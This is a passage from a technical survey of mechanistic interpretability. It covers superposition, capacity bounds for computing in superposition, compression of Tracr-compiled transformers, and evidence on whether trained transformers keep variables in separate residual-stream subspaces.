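The evidence that groups help is therefore weak, because the difference is clear only at the middle size and each result comes from a single training run. On a second dataset, the single query did worse than an ordinary stream at 1 billion parameters, while separate groups kept their advantage. However, that experiment started the queries at random values, and the Kimi Team says they must start at zero. Luo and colleagues also found a much larger slowdown than the Kimi Team did. Reference implementations of the full version trained at 0.2 to 0.5 times the ordinary speed, and Luo and colleagues' optimised code reached 0.55 to 0.88 times.

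González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, combine an ordinary stream with a matrix like Mak and Flanigan's, so the storage doesn't grow with depth. Before a layer writes the vector v under the key k, the network looks up what the matrix M already returns for that key. It then stores only the difference:

$$M \leftarrow M + (v - Mk)\,\kappa^{\top}$$

The vector κ depends on k and on the keys that earlier layers used. Apart from some learned weighting, this update is the hand-built "new minus old" rule for overwriting a slot, applied to a key instead of a fixed set of coordinates. In models with 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters, this design predicted text better than an ordinary stream, hyper-connections or attention residuals. With custom code, it ran at a comparable speed.

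## Packing variables into overlapping directions

Variables whose dimensions add up to more than d cannot all have clean linear reads, so exact slots eventually fill the stream, even if their codes are short. A stream can hold more if the builder accepts small read errors. It can then store more features than it has dimensions, in directions that are not all at right angles, which researchers call superposition. A feature is any property that may or may not hold at a position. In a compiled model, each dimension of a one-hot slot represents a feature, such as "the token is x".

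### Why rare features can share dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to pass n numbers through m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and recover them on the other side. The same matrix W does both jobs:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \max(0,\; W^{\top}h + b)$$

Column Wᵢ of the matrix is the direction in which the network stores feature i. In the training data, each feature is 0 with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Errors on some features count more than errors on others.

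With five features and two dimensions, the solution depended on how often the features were active. When they were always active, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each was zero 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

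The simplest case is an opposite pair, where one dimension holds a − b and the two variables are read as max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a). Both reads are exact as long as a or b is 0. If both are 1, the dimension holds 0 and both reads return 0.

The pentagon needs a threshold as well. Neighbouring corners are 72° apart, so an active feature also produces a reading of 0.309 in each neighbour. If features are either 0 or 1, a builder can lengthen the vectors so that WᵢᵀWᵢ = 1.447 and set every bias to −0.447. Then the active feature reads 1.447 − 0.447 = 1, its neighbours read 0.447 − 0.447 = 0, and the two far corners are negative, which the maximum turns into 0. Five features fit exactly into two dimensions, provided that only one is active at a time. If two features that are not neighbours are active together, both read 0 and the inactive feature between them reads 0.447.

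How often this happens depends on S. With five independent features that are each on 10% of the time, two or more are on in about 8% of cases. If each is on 20% of the time, this rises to about 26%.

Without the maximum, the network never stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues explain this with the loss of the linear version, which has roughly the form

$$\sum_i I_i\,\big(1 - |W_i|^2\big)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

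where I is the importance of a feature. The left-hand sum falls when the network stores more features, and the right-hand sum rises when their directions overlap. In a linear network the overlap always costs at least as much as it gains. With the maximum, a negative overlap costs nothing when a single feature is on, and a negative bias can turn small positive overlaps into negative ones.

Features that never occur together are the best candidates for sharing dimensions. In further experiments, the network gave such features opposite directions, while it put features that always occurred together at right angles when there was room. With two sets of ten co-occurring features in ten dimensions, it made each set nearly orthogonal within itself and let the two sets overlap. This resembles register allocation. When there was room for only one of two features that always occurred together, the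 network stored their sum.

These results come from small networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks. The amount of sharing also depends on training settings. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) trained similar networks with 1,000 features and found that nearly every feature ended up with a vector of length about 1 (stored) or about 0 (dropped). Changing the weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, changed how many features the network stored.

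### How many directions fit

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with d. To see why, draw N unit vectors at random. The chance that two of them have a dot product larger than ε in absolute value is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of bad pairs is below N²e^(−dε²/2). If that is at most 1, some choice of vectors has no bad pair at all, which allows

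$$N = e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$$

directions. For d = 1,024 and ε = 0.2 this is about 28,000, and for d = 4,096 with the same ε it is about 6 × 10¹⁷. The exponential growth only helps once dε² is fairly large, though. With d = 1,024 and ε = 0.1 the formula guarantees only 13 directions, far fewer than the 1,024 that are exactly orthogonal.

Small overlaps between pairs don't guarantee small errors, because a read collects an overlap from every other feature that is on. Let the stream be the sum of the unit vectors v_j of all active features. A layer that reads feature i by taking the dot product with vᵢ gets

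$$v_i \cdot x = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i,\ j \text{ active}} v_i \cdot v_j$$

where aᵢ is 1 if feature i is on and 0 otherwise. The sum is the interference. For random directions, its size follows from a symmetry argument. Rotate the space so that vᵢ is (1, 0, …, 0). Then vᵢ · v_j is simply the first entry of v_j. The squares of the d entries of v_j add up to 1, and no entry is special, so each square is 1/d on average. The entry is as often negative as positive, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 1/d. With s other active features in independent directions the variances add:

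$$\text{standard deviation of the interference} = \sqrt{s/d}$$

With 16 others in 1,024 dimensions, this is √(1/64) = 0.125. But the builder draws the directions only once, so if the same 16 features always occur together, they produce the same error every time, and it may be unusually large.

### When a threshold removes the interference

A layer can read a feature that is either 0 or 1 by placing a threshold at ½. The read is correct whenever the interference is below ½, which is four standard deviations in the example above. Interference exceeds that in about one read in 30,000, so if the stream stores 100,000 features, then at each position about three features that are off will appear to be on.

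The chance of crossing the threshold is at most about e^(−d/8s), so to expect less than one false reading among N features, a builder needs

$$s < \frac{d}{8 \ln N}$$

For 1,024 dimensions and 100,000 features, s can be at most about 11.

This condition makes packing a poor fit for ordinary program variables. For 40 variables with 32 possible values each, exact one-hot slots need 1,280 dimensions and binary codes need 200. Every variable has a value at every position, so 40 of the 1,280 features are always on. By the formula, random directions with thresholds would then take about 2,300 dimensions. Packing saves dimensions when most variables are empty at most positions. For 10,000 yes-or-no flags of which at most ten are on at any position, the formula gives about 740 dimensions instead of 10,000. The builder also has to encode "no" as the zero vector, since giving "no" its own direction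 would make every flag active at every position.

Thresholds can fully remove interference only when the values come from a fixed set. If a slot holds an arbitrary number, a threshold can still silence the slot when it is empty, but a 3 with interference of 0.1 looks the same as a true 3.1. Cleaning also takes hidden units. A layer that gives each flag its own unit needs 10,000 units to clean all 10,000 flags, although other constructions need far fewer units than flags when few flags are on. If the layer writes the cleaned flags back in the same directions, they interfere again at the next read, so cleaning keeps errors from growing from layer to layer but doesn't remove their source.

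### Compressing a compiled model

Tracr's compiled models provide a way to test which variables training chooses to overlap, because every dimension of their stream has a known meaning. Lindner and colleagues added a single matrix W to a finished model. It has d rows and D columns, where D is the original width and d the smaller width to which they want to compress. A layer f that used to read from and write to the D-dimensional stream now works like this:

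$$z \leftarrow z + W f(W^{\top} z)$$

Here z is the compressed stream. Wᵀ expands it to D dimensions before each read, and W compresses the result back to d dimensions after each write. All layers share the same W, and training changes no other weights, so for `frac_prevs` with d = 6 it adjusts only 6 × 14 = 84 numbers.

The loss has two terms with equal weight. One compares the final outputs of the compressed and the original model, using cross-entropy for categorical outputs and squared error for numbers. The other adds up the squared differences between the two models' layer outputs, which is meant to keep the compressed model on the same computation:

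$$\mathcal{L} = \text{loss}\big(f(x),\, \hat f_W(x)\big) + \sum_{\text{layers } i} \big|h_i(x) - \hat h_{W,i}(x)\big|^2$$

Compression could reduce the width of the `frac_prevs` model from 14 to 6 dimensions with practically no loss in performance, but the model got worse below 6. Clearing dead slots could only have reduced the width to 12. Compression can go lower because it also changes the embedding.

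To see where the variables went, Lindner and colleagues examined the matrix WᵀW for a slightly wider version with d = 8. An entry in this matrix shows how much of one original dimension leaks into the read of another. Three groups emerged:

| Original dimensions | After compression to 8 |
|---|---|
| token "x", `is_x`, `frac_prevs` | mostly a dimension each |
| positions 0 to 4 | overlapping directions |
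| tokens "a", "b", "c" | gone |

The model can discard the letters a, b and c because the program only checks whether a token is "x". The position codes overlap, which fits the toy models because only one of the five position features is active for any token. The toy models did not predict the overlap between `is_x` and the token dimension for "x", since both features are active at the same positions after the MLP layer and the toy models keep such features in separate directions. Lindner and colleagues attribute this overlap to the two features carrying the same information.

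Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard way to compress data linearly, keeps the directions in which the stream varies most over the inputs, whether or not a later layer uses them. The dimension for "a" varies a good deal, so PCA is likely to keep it. `frac_prevs` is a fraction that varies less, but it is the program's entire output. Lindner and colleagues' training compresses according to what the computation needs, so it keeps `frac_prevs` and drops the "a".

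Some of this pattern may be specific to the set-up. The optimiser included weight decay, which affects how much toy models overlap their features. The compressed model also uses the same W at every layer, so its variables can share directions, but it can't reassign a direction from a variable that is no longer needed to a new one, as a builder who clears slots can.

### When the program stops describing the model

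The compressed version of `sort_unique` sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs did not match the compiled model's. The average cosine similarity between them stayed around 0.8, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. Lindner and colleagues traced the mismatch to the variable that holds each token's target position. The compiled model stores it as a one-hot code, while the compressed model seems to store it as a single number in one dimension.

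People test interpretability methods on compiled models because they know the right answer beforehand. Suppose a method reports that the compressed sorting model stores the target position as a number along one direction. This is correct for the network, but it would be scored as wrong against Tracr's labels, because the program has a one-hot variable there. A benchmark built from such models would penalise methods for being correct, and its author would not notice the problem from the models' accuracy, which is nearly perfect.

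The change happened even though every layer was frozen and half of the loss penalized deviations in the layer outputs. Lindner and colleagues mention less constrained versions, with a separate matrix for each layer or with trainable layers, which would probably resemble real networks more closely and depart further from the program. They also see the discrepancy as an opportunity to study which encodings networks prefer.

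*Computation in Superposition* describes a comparable shortcut in another small setting, where networks were trained to memorise the names of famous athletes. The networks used superposition, but also encodings that avoid the need for it. A hand-built version of the learned shortcut needs only two neurons for any number of name pairs.

### Training a new network to follow the program

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) object in *InterpBench* that linear compression doesn't change a compiled model's structure, so parts of the network that were entirely zero stay zero. They instead train a new transformer from scratch and force it to follow the compiled one. Their collection contains 86 small transformers, 85 of which follow Tracr programs.

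Their method builds on interchange interventions. An interchange intervention runs a network on a base input but replaces the output of one component with the output that this component produced on a different, source input. Take `frac_prevs` with the base input "xacx" and the source input "aaxa", and swap the output of the MLP layer that computes `is_x`:

| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
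|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` on the base input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `is_x` on the source input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Normal output on the base input | 1 | ½ | ⅓ | ½ |
| Output after the swap | 0 | 0 | ⅓ | ¼ |

Interchange intervention training, an older method, pairs each component of the compiled model with one in the new network. It makes the same swap in both and trains the new network to match the compiled model's output. A network that only produces the right answers would fail, because after the swap the target is no longer the right answer for "xacx".

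The older method never swaps the outputs of components without a partner, so they can take over part of the computation while the paired components still behave as they should. Gupta and colleagues found that in networks trained with this method, components outside the intended circuit did affect the output. To prevent this, strict interchange intervention training also swaps the outputs of unpaired components and adds a loss term that penalizes any change in the final output.

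Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until each passed every test of both types on the validation data. The models' weights are distributed much like those of ordinarily trained networks, and a circuit-finding tool behaved more like it does on ordinary networks when run on these models than when run on Tracr models. When they compared five such tools on these models, they found a clear difference between two that had performed about equally in earlier tests on manually discovered circuits.

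Swapping the outputs of components outside the circuit, or replacing them with their averages, has almost no effect, but replacing them with zeros does have an effect. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be entirely faithful to the program, though they note that many researchers consider replacement with zeros an unreliable test.

The collection has a more basic limit for studying where a network keeps its variables, because its method pairs whole attention heads and MLP layers, not subspaces of the stream. The method establishes that a certain MLP layer computes `is_x`, but the network can encode `is_x` in any way that later layers can use. If the network switched from a one-hot code to a number, the method would not detect the change. This does not undermine the benchmark, which makes no claim about codes. Gupta and colleagues suggest training on subspaces as a next step.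 They also note that each model performs one small task and so has too few features to show superposition.

More recent work uses the technique to produce many versions of one program. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six RASP-based transformers that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, and trained 100 variants of each. All 600 variants were at least 96% accurate. Streams of variants that followed the same program were close to linear transformations of one another. On a scale where 1 means that two programs are indistinguishable by their similarity test, the four programs based on sorting scored 0.43 on average with each other, and 0.01 with the two based on counting. This is some evidence that a program can be recognised from the stream up to a change of directions, although training had explicitly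 imposed these programs.

### Storing features and computing with them

The exponential number of directions applies to storing features. A useful layer must also combine features and write new ones, and the limits on this are much tighter.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, start with what a later layer needs from a stored feature. It is not enough that some threshold separates the cases where the feature is on from those where it is off, because the gap between them can be arbitrarily small, and then even an MLP layer may be unable to compute the AND of two such features. They require a read vector r for each feature f that comes within ε of the right value on every allowed input:

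$$|r \cdot x - f| < \varepsilon$$

Their test problem is to compute the AND of every pair among m Boolean features in one MLP layer. With one neuron per pair, each computing max(0, a + b − 1), 1,000 features take 499,500 neurons. If at most s features are on at once, far fewer are enough. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1:

$$h = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_{k \in \text{subset}} b_k - 1\Big)$$

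A later layer reads "feature 1 and feature 2" by averaging all the neurons whose subsets contain both. If there are 10,000 neurons and each neuron includes each feature with probability 0.05, about 25 neurons contain any given pair. When both features are on, all 25 output at least 1. When only features 1 and 5 are on, about 5% of the 25 wrongly output 1, because their subsets also contain feature 5. The average is then around 0.05, close to the correct 0.

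That is the typical error. A guarantee for every pair and every allowed input takes more neurons, on the order of (log m)⁸/ε² in the proof. This grows very slowly with m, but for m = 1,000, (log m)⁸ is already about 5 million, ten times the number of pairs. The constants in such proofs are usually pessimistic, and Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe only what happens as m becomes large.

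If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the width must grow faster. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it grows as √m in the paper's theorem and as m^(2/3), a weaker result, in the abstract. Hänni and colleagues then add layers that correct errors between steps. With these layers, a network of width d can imitate a many-layer Boolean circuit of width about d^1.5, again ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 1,024, that is about 33,000. Only a few of the circuit's intermediate results may be on at each step.

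The random subsets suggest that a network doesn't need carefully chosen weights. Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a wide enough layer with random weights, there are read vectors that recover every pairwise AND. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained a toy model on this problem and found a dense pattern, in which each AND uses many neurons. Freezing the input weights at random values and training only the reads produced a similar pattern, and learning the input weights improved the loss only by a constant factor.

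### A limit from counting

In the all-pairs problem, the layer always computes the AND of every pair of inputs, and each later reader has to select the one it uses. A program needs only particular ANDs. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, ask how large a network must be for its weights to specify any chosen list of m′ ANDs. They prove a lower bound on its size by counting the possible lists.

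Take 1,000 input features and a list of 1,000 pairs. There are 499,500 possible pairs for each entry, and therefore about 499,500¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists. Writing down one of them takes about 18,900 bits. Two different lists give different outputs on some input, so a network that can compute every list needs at least that many bits in its weights. In general the minimum is on the order of m′ log m′ bits. If the weights form square n × n matrices with a fixed number of bits per weight and a fixed number of layers, n² has to keep pace:

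$$n \ge c\,\sqrt{m' \log m'}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m' \le C\,\frac{n^2}{\log n}$$

with constants c and C that don't depend on the size of the problem. The argument doesn't assume anything about the activation function or the way the layers are connected, and Adler and Shavit extend it to networks that err on some inputs. It applies even to inputs with only two active features. A stream of 1,024 dimensions could therefore store an astronomical number of sparse features, but a layer of that width could compute only on the order of 100,000 of them, if C is about 1.

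The same limit applies even when a network only moves features around. If it must be able to rearrange m features into any order, its weights have to distinguish m! cases, which takes about 8,500 bits for 1,000 features.

Adler and Shavit also construct networks that nearly reach the bound, with on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons and m′ log² m′ weights. Their abstract puts the logarithm under the root, which would match the lower bound, but in the body they claim only to come within a factor of √(log m′). The networks compute exact outputs, with both inputs and outputs in superposition, and can be chained to any depth without accumulating errors. When each input affects only a few outputs, the network first routes inputs into channels that belong to particular outputs. Adler and Shavit report that later experiments found this type of routing in small networks trained by ordinary gradient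 descent.

This packing requires that few features be active. The basic construction allows only a constant number of active features, and raising the limit to v multiplies the resources needed by about v·2ᵛ·log m. For v = 10, v·2ᵛ alone is 10,240.

The table lists the width each task needs, up to constants and, except in the top row, logarithms:

| Task | Width | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Store N features | log N | few active, small errors |
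| All pairwise ANDs of m stored features (Hänni and colleagues) | √m or m^(2/3) | few active, small errors, readers select the result |
| Any chosen list of m′ ANDs, minimum (Adler and Shavit) | √m′ | weights must be able to specify every list |
| Any chosen list of m′ ANDs, construction (Adler and Shavit) | √m′ | few active, exact outputs |
| A circuit of width m over many layers (Hänni and colleagues) | m^(2/3) | few active at every step |

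*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, likewise presents the gap between storing and computing as exponential.

### What a compiler could gain

The bounds allow a compiler to make a network narrower, but not to reduce the information needed to specify it. A plain compiled network with one neuron per AND must record two inputs for each output. For 1,000 ANDs over 1,000 features, this takes about 20,000 bits, close to the minimum of 18,900. Superposition removes the zeros around the nonzero weights in the full matrices, which saves a lot of memory when the hardware stores every zero and much less when the weights are in a sparse format.

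To use these constructions, a compiler would need a bound on how many features can be active at one position. Tracr lists the values each variable can take, but not which values of different variables occur together, so it has no such bound. It also gives every categorical variable a code at every position, which is the worst case for packing. A compiler could do better by leaving a variable at zero wherever the program doesn't need it, and by adding layers that clean up errors before they spread. The extra layers would make the network deeper but allow it to be narrower.

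Packing could apply to whole programs as well as single variables. *Circuits in Superposition* extends the framework from Boolean gates to many small neural networks inside one larger network. When many networks share directions, each receives noise from the others, but the noise terms are roughly at right angles, so their combined length grows only with the square root of the number of terms.

The proofs about ANDs don't cover slots that hold arbitrary numbers, where rounding can't correct the errors. The compressed `frac_prevs` model is consistent with this, since its position codes overlap but the fraction it computes has a mostly separate dimension.

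## Whether ordinary trained transformers keep variables apart

Tracr puts variables in separate slots because Lindner and colleagues designed it to. Ordinary training only rewards good predictions, so a trained network might keep its variables in slots, in overlapping directions or in no recognisable form. The claim that it stores variables like a compiled program contains four smaller claims, and each needs its own test:

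- Size: a variable occupies a linear subspace much smaller than the stream.
- Separation: the subspaces of different variables are at right angles.
- Persistence: a value stays in its subspace until a layer has read it or clears it.
- Swap: replacing the content of one subspace with its content from another input changes the output as the program predicts.

In the compiled `frac_prevs` model, `is_x` passes all four tests. It occupies one dimension that no other variable uses, and its value stays there from the first MLP layer to the output. The swap shown earlier changed the last output from ½ to ¼, as the program requires.

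The separation test is easier to pass than it looks, because any two small subspaces of a wide stream are nearly at right angles. If the columns of U and V are orthonormal bases of subspaces with a and b dimensions, their overlap is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{a}\,\lVert U^{\top}V\rVert_F^2$$

where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 0 at right angles and 1 if the second subspace contains the first. Between random subspaces it averages b/d, because a random unit vector has 1/d of its squared length along each of the b axes. For 10 and 26 dimensions in a stream of 512, that is about 0.05. A small overlap is only evidence of separate slots if it is well below this level, or if the network started with a much larger one.

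### Following chains of assignments

The two-line program with `k = 2` and `j = k` is a miniature of the task that Wu and colleagues used. Their programs have 17 lines, of which 16 assign a digit or another variable to a letter and the last asks for a variable's value. In shortened form:

```
k=2
j=k
b=j
w=j
#w:
```

The answer is 2, three steps back from `w`. The line `b=j` is a distractor. Chains have one to four steps, in equal shares. The network resembles GPT-2, with 12 layers of 8 heads, a 512-dimensional stream and 37.8 million parameters. After training on 450,000 programs, it answered more than 99.9% of unseen ones correctly, which it achieved in three phases:

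| Training steps | Accuracy | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | outputs some digit, almost at random |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | often returns the number on the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | rises above 99% | follows the chain |

The shortcut of the middle phase works fairly well because long chains tend to start near the top of a program.

To trace the number through the fully trained network, Wu and colleagues changed the digit at the start of the queried chain and ran the network on both versions of the program. They then copied the residual stream at one token and one layer from the changed run into the original. If the output switched to the new digit, the stream at that token and layer carried the number. In most programs, the number moves along the chain from the right-hand side of one assignment to the right-hand side of the next, mainly between layers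 6 and 9. One head in layer 8 handles both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network encodes the number the same way at different positions, as a compiled slot would.

The shortcut never disappears, however, so the trained network has two routes where a compiled program would have one. When the answer is on the first line, the number often goes straight to the final colon in an early layer, and swaps at that token succeeded more than 80% of the time throughout training. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network builds the general method on top of the shortcut and overrides the shortcut only when necessary.

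To find the subspaces, they also reduced the 512-dimensional streams at the right-hand sides of the assignments to 256 principal components. They trained two linear classifiers on these components, one for the digit and one for the variable's name, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The digit classifier kept 10 components and the name classifier 26. Swapping only the 10 digit components at the input to layer 6 changed the output as predicted in 92.17% of cases, and swapping the 26 name components did so in 87.08%.

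This is good evidence about the size of the subspaces and the effects of swapping their contents. The two subspaces together occupy 7% of the stream. Their widths match those of one-hot codes for ten digits and 26 letters, but this may be a coincidence, since the penalty's strength affects how many components survive. The failed swaps (8% and 13%) show that the subspaces miss something, whereas a swap in a Tracr model always has the predicted effect.

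Finding two distinct subspaces is weaker evidence of separation than it seems. Principal components are orthogonal by construction, so two sets that share no component are orthogonal whatever the network does. If the two programs in a swap differ only in the digit, the swap also can't show whether the digit subspace carries part of the name, because the name is the same in both runs.

At each token, swapping the number changes the network's output for only a few layers, until a later token has read it. This doesn't show whether the network then clears the number. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network tracks only what it needs to follow the chain, not the state of the whole program. These results come from one small model and one synthetic language.

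### Pointers in a large language model

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found a similar lookup in existing trained models, mainly Llama-3-70B-Instruct but also Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B. They wrote short stories in which two characters each fill a container. In one, Bob fills the first with beer and Carla fills the second with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the second contains.

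They propose that the model gives every character, container and drink an ordering ID, meaning "first" or "second", and answers in three steps:

1. At each drink's token, heads collect the IDs of the character and the container that go with it. These form an address, stored next to the ID of the drink.
2. At the last token of the prompt, the IDs of the character and container in the question form a pointer. A head matches the pointer to the addresses and brings back the ID of the right drink, here "second".
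3. That ID is itself a pointer. A head finds the drink with the ID "second" and copies the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each such match a lookback. To test the last one, they used a second story with the characters in the opposite order and new drinks, so that Carla comes first and has tea. They copied the stream at the last token from this story into the original. The output depended on the layer:

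| Layer of the swap | Output | Content of the stream |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | beer | the pointer "first" |
| after 56 | tea | the drink itself |

The answer "beer" is striking because it is wrong for both stories. In the middle layers, the stream at the last token evidently holds a reference to whichever drink comes first, which the model then looks up in the original story. The drink itself enters the stream at that token between layers 52 and 56.

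In another experiment, a sentence in the story says that one character can see the other's actions, so the model must update what the first character knows. Copying the residual stream at that sentence from a run on a version where the character can see them changes the answer only up to about layer 23. Copying the stream at the later tokens changes it only from about layer 31. Between those layers, neither copy changes the answer alone, but both together do. Prakash and colleagues explain this as a lookup in which one copy changes the address and the other the pointer, so making only one copy leaves them mismatched.

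The study's strength is its swap test, which succeeds in models trained on ordinary text. Prakash and colleagues also trained a mask that selects a few directions of the stream for each variable, and swapping only the selected directions gave the same pattern as swapping the whole vector. This result meets the size test, though an ID that only distinguishes "first" from "second" needs just one dimension.

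The experiment on the drink's token moves the address and ID together, so whether they occupy different subspaces is still an open question. The layer ranges fit the persistence test, since each reference stays usable until the lookup that needs it, but an old pointer may remain in the stream unread. The experiments used 80 stories about which the model answered correctly, all built from fixed templates with two characters.

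### Independent factors in separate subspaces

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from several parallel hidden processes to examine directly whether the networks keep variables apart. Each process has a hidden state and emits a symbol at every step. The network receives one token per step, a whole number that represents the combination of all the symbols, and nothing in the data marks which part came from which process.

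To predict the next token well, the network needs to know how likely each hidden state is, given the tokens so far. With three possible states, the three probabilities sum to 1, so they vary in two dimensions. For N such processes, there are two natural ways to store this information:

$$\text{joint: } 3^N - 1 \text{ dimensions}, \qquad \text{factored: } 2N \text{ dimensions}$$

The joint representation has a probability for every combination of states, while the factored one has a separate two-dimensional subspace for each process, as a compiler would arrange it. The experiments used five processes, three with ordinary hidden states and two of a more general kind with states of the same dimension. For these, the joint representation takes 242 dimensions and the factored one takes 10. With ten processes, the numbers would be 59,048 and 20.

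A factored representation loses nothing if the processes are independent given the tokens, because the probability of a combination is then the product of the separate probabilities. Otherwise, it loses information about how the processes depend on each other. Suppose two hidden bits are certain to be equal, and 0 and 1 are equally likely. Each bit alone is 0 or 1 with probability ½, so a factored representation would give probability ¼ to each of the four combinations, including the two that are impossible.

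The main model has four layers and a width of 120. Its activations needed about 100 dimensions to account for 95% of their variance before training and 11 afterwards. By this measure, the factored hypothesis predicts 10 dimensions and the joint hypothesis predicts 135. A 120-dimensional stream could not hold the full joint representation, so a second model with a width of 480 is a better test, and it gave similar results.

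To measure separation, Shai and colleagues varied the symbols of one process while keeping the other four fixed, and counted the dimensions in which the stream changed. If the processes were exactly separate, the counts for all five would add up to the number of dimensions they occupied together. At the start of training, the sum was far larger, so the processes shared directions. After training, the sum was 14 and the processes together occupied 12 dimensions. Because the overlap fell during training, the near-orthogonality did not arise by chance. Even the token embedding split each token into its five hidden parts, using about 12 dimensions.

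Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes the beliefs about the processes correlated and the factored version inaccurate. At every noise level, the network still settled into about 10 dimensions within a few hundred steps. With little noise it stayed there, but with more noise it later expanded into more dimensions and made better predictions. They interpreted this as a preference for factoring built into how transformers learn. Recurrent networks showed this preference only partly.

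The results are strong evidence about the size and separation of the slots, but the evidence is geometric and doesn't show how long a value lasts or what swapping values would do. The slots also hold probabilities instead of definite values. The most important limitation is that the data were built from independent parts, and the sequences in the main experiments have only eight tokens. Shai and colleagues consider it plausible that the result extends to large models, where it would save an enormous number of dimensions, but natural text doesn't come with known factors to check against.

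### Overlap inside a slot

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, argue that superposition and slots can coexist, though they seem contradictory. The values of one variable never occur together, so they can share directions with little interference, as in the toy models. Different variables have values at the same time, so they need separate subspaces.

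One test of this used the toy network of Elhage, Hume and colleagues, with 40 features and 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, and at most one feature in each group was active at a time. After training, features within a group overlapped, and features from different groups were at right angles. Each group took only five dimensions, a quarter of what a one-hot slot would need.

In a language model nobody knows the groups beforehand, so Huang and Hahn devised a method that finds them from activations alone. It rotates the stream with an orthogonal matrix R, divides the rotated coordinates into blocks, and adjusts R to bring each point close to its nearest neighbour within every block:

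$$\min_R\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{blocks } s}\;\sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{dist}\big((Rh_n)^{(s)},\, (Rh_{n^*})^{(s)}\big)$$

Here h_n is one of N activations and n* is the index of its nearest neighbour in that block. An example with two variables of three values each shows why this should work. If each block contains exactly one variable, its points fall on three spots, and most points have a neighbour at distance zero. A block that mixes the two variables has up to nine spots, so neighbours are farther away on average. The method merges blocks that share a lot of information.

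In GPT-2 small, a 768-dimensional model from 2019, the blocks at layer 4 included one for the current token, one for the previous token, one for the position and one for the general topic. Huang and Hahn also used two circuits that other researchers had already traced. One predicts "Mary" as the next word when John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, and the other handles comparisons between years. For five pieces of information, such as the previous token or the position of a name, they swapped each block in turn and measured how unequally the effect was spread over the blocks. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for an even spread and close to 1 if a single block has all the effect, and they regard values above 0.6 as satisfactory.

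The method averaged 0.71, against 0.56 for the best alternative and 0.21 for a random rotation. It failed in some cases, such as the repeated name in layer 8, where the raw score was 0.50. Huang and Hahn chose the settings that did best on these same tests, so 0.71 is probably a little too high.

An experiment on a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, set up conflicts between the model's knowledge and its prompt. The prompt claims that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and later asks which field his prize was in. Swapping one 256-dimensional block of the residual stream affected how the model used its stored knowledge but not how it used the prompt, and swapping a 64-dimensional block did the reverse. Each swap replaced the block at all tokens at once, and the detailed circuits are unknown, so the results show that the two routes depend on different parts of the stream, but not what each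 part stores.

The separation test doesn't apply to the blocks, because R makes them orthogonal by construction. The informative result is that information concentrates in one block, which the construction doesn't guarantee. The method also starts with blocks of at least 32 dimensions, so it can't isolate a variable with two or three values.

Overlap within slots doesn't establish how crowded the residual stream is. Elhage and colleagues inferred superposition from the number of neurons per dimension, but that ratio doesn't show whether the overlapping things are variables like those in a program.

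In the same study, Elhage and colleagues analysed the token embeddings and the output matrix together and found that some dimensions served only one of the two, while others served both. In the compiled `frac_prevs` model, the embedding and the output matrix share no dimensions. The direct path from the embedding to the output helps predict which token usually follows the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The output matrix can only use that path by reading what the embedding wrote, so sharing isn't necessarily a failure of separation.

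### Narrow channels between heads

If a variable has a slot, the heads that write it and the heads that read it must use the same few directions, and this overlap should be visible in the weights. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) looked for such directions in GPT-2 small, starting from pairs of heads that earlier work had shown to interact in the John and Mary task. In that task, "inhibition heads" stop a later "mover head" from copying the repeated name.

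They measured how well two heads fit together with a score that Elhage and colleagues had introduced, the size of the virtual weight relative to the two matrices:

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

Here W is the writer's matrix and R the reader's. Scores for complete heads were mostly noise, and heads known to interact often scored no higher than random ones. Merullo and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. One part of an inhibition head then stood out, in one case scoring five standard deviations above the head's average. A head that detects repeated tokens communicates with the inhibition heads through two parts. But they found no such narrow channel for the key of an induction head, possibly because this channel has to carry the identity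 of the previous token, out of some 50,000, while the inhibition heads only need to indicate which of two names to avoid.

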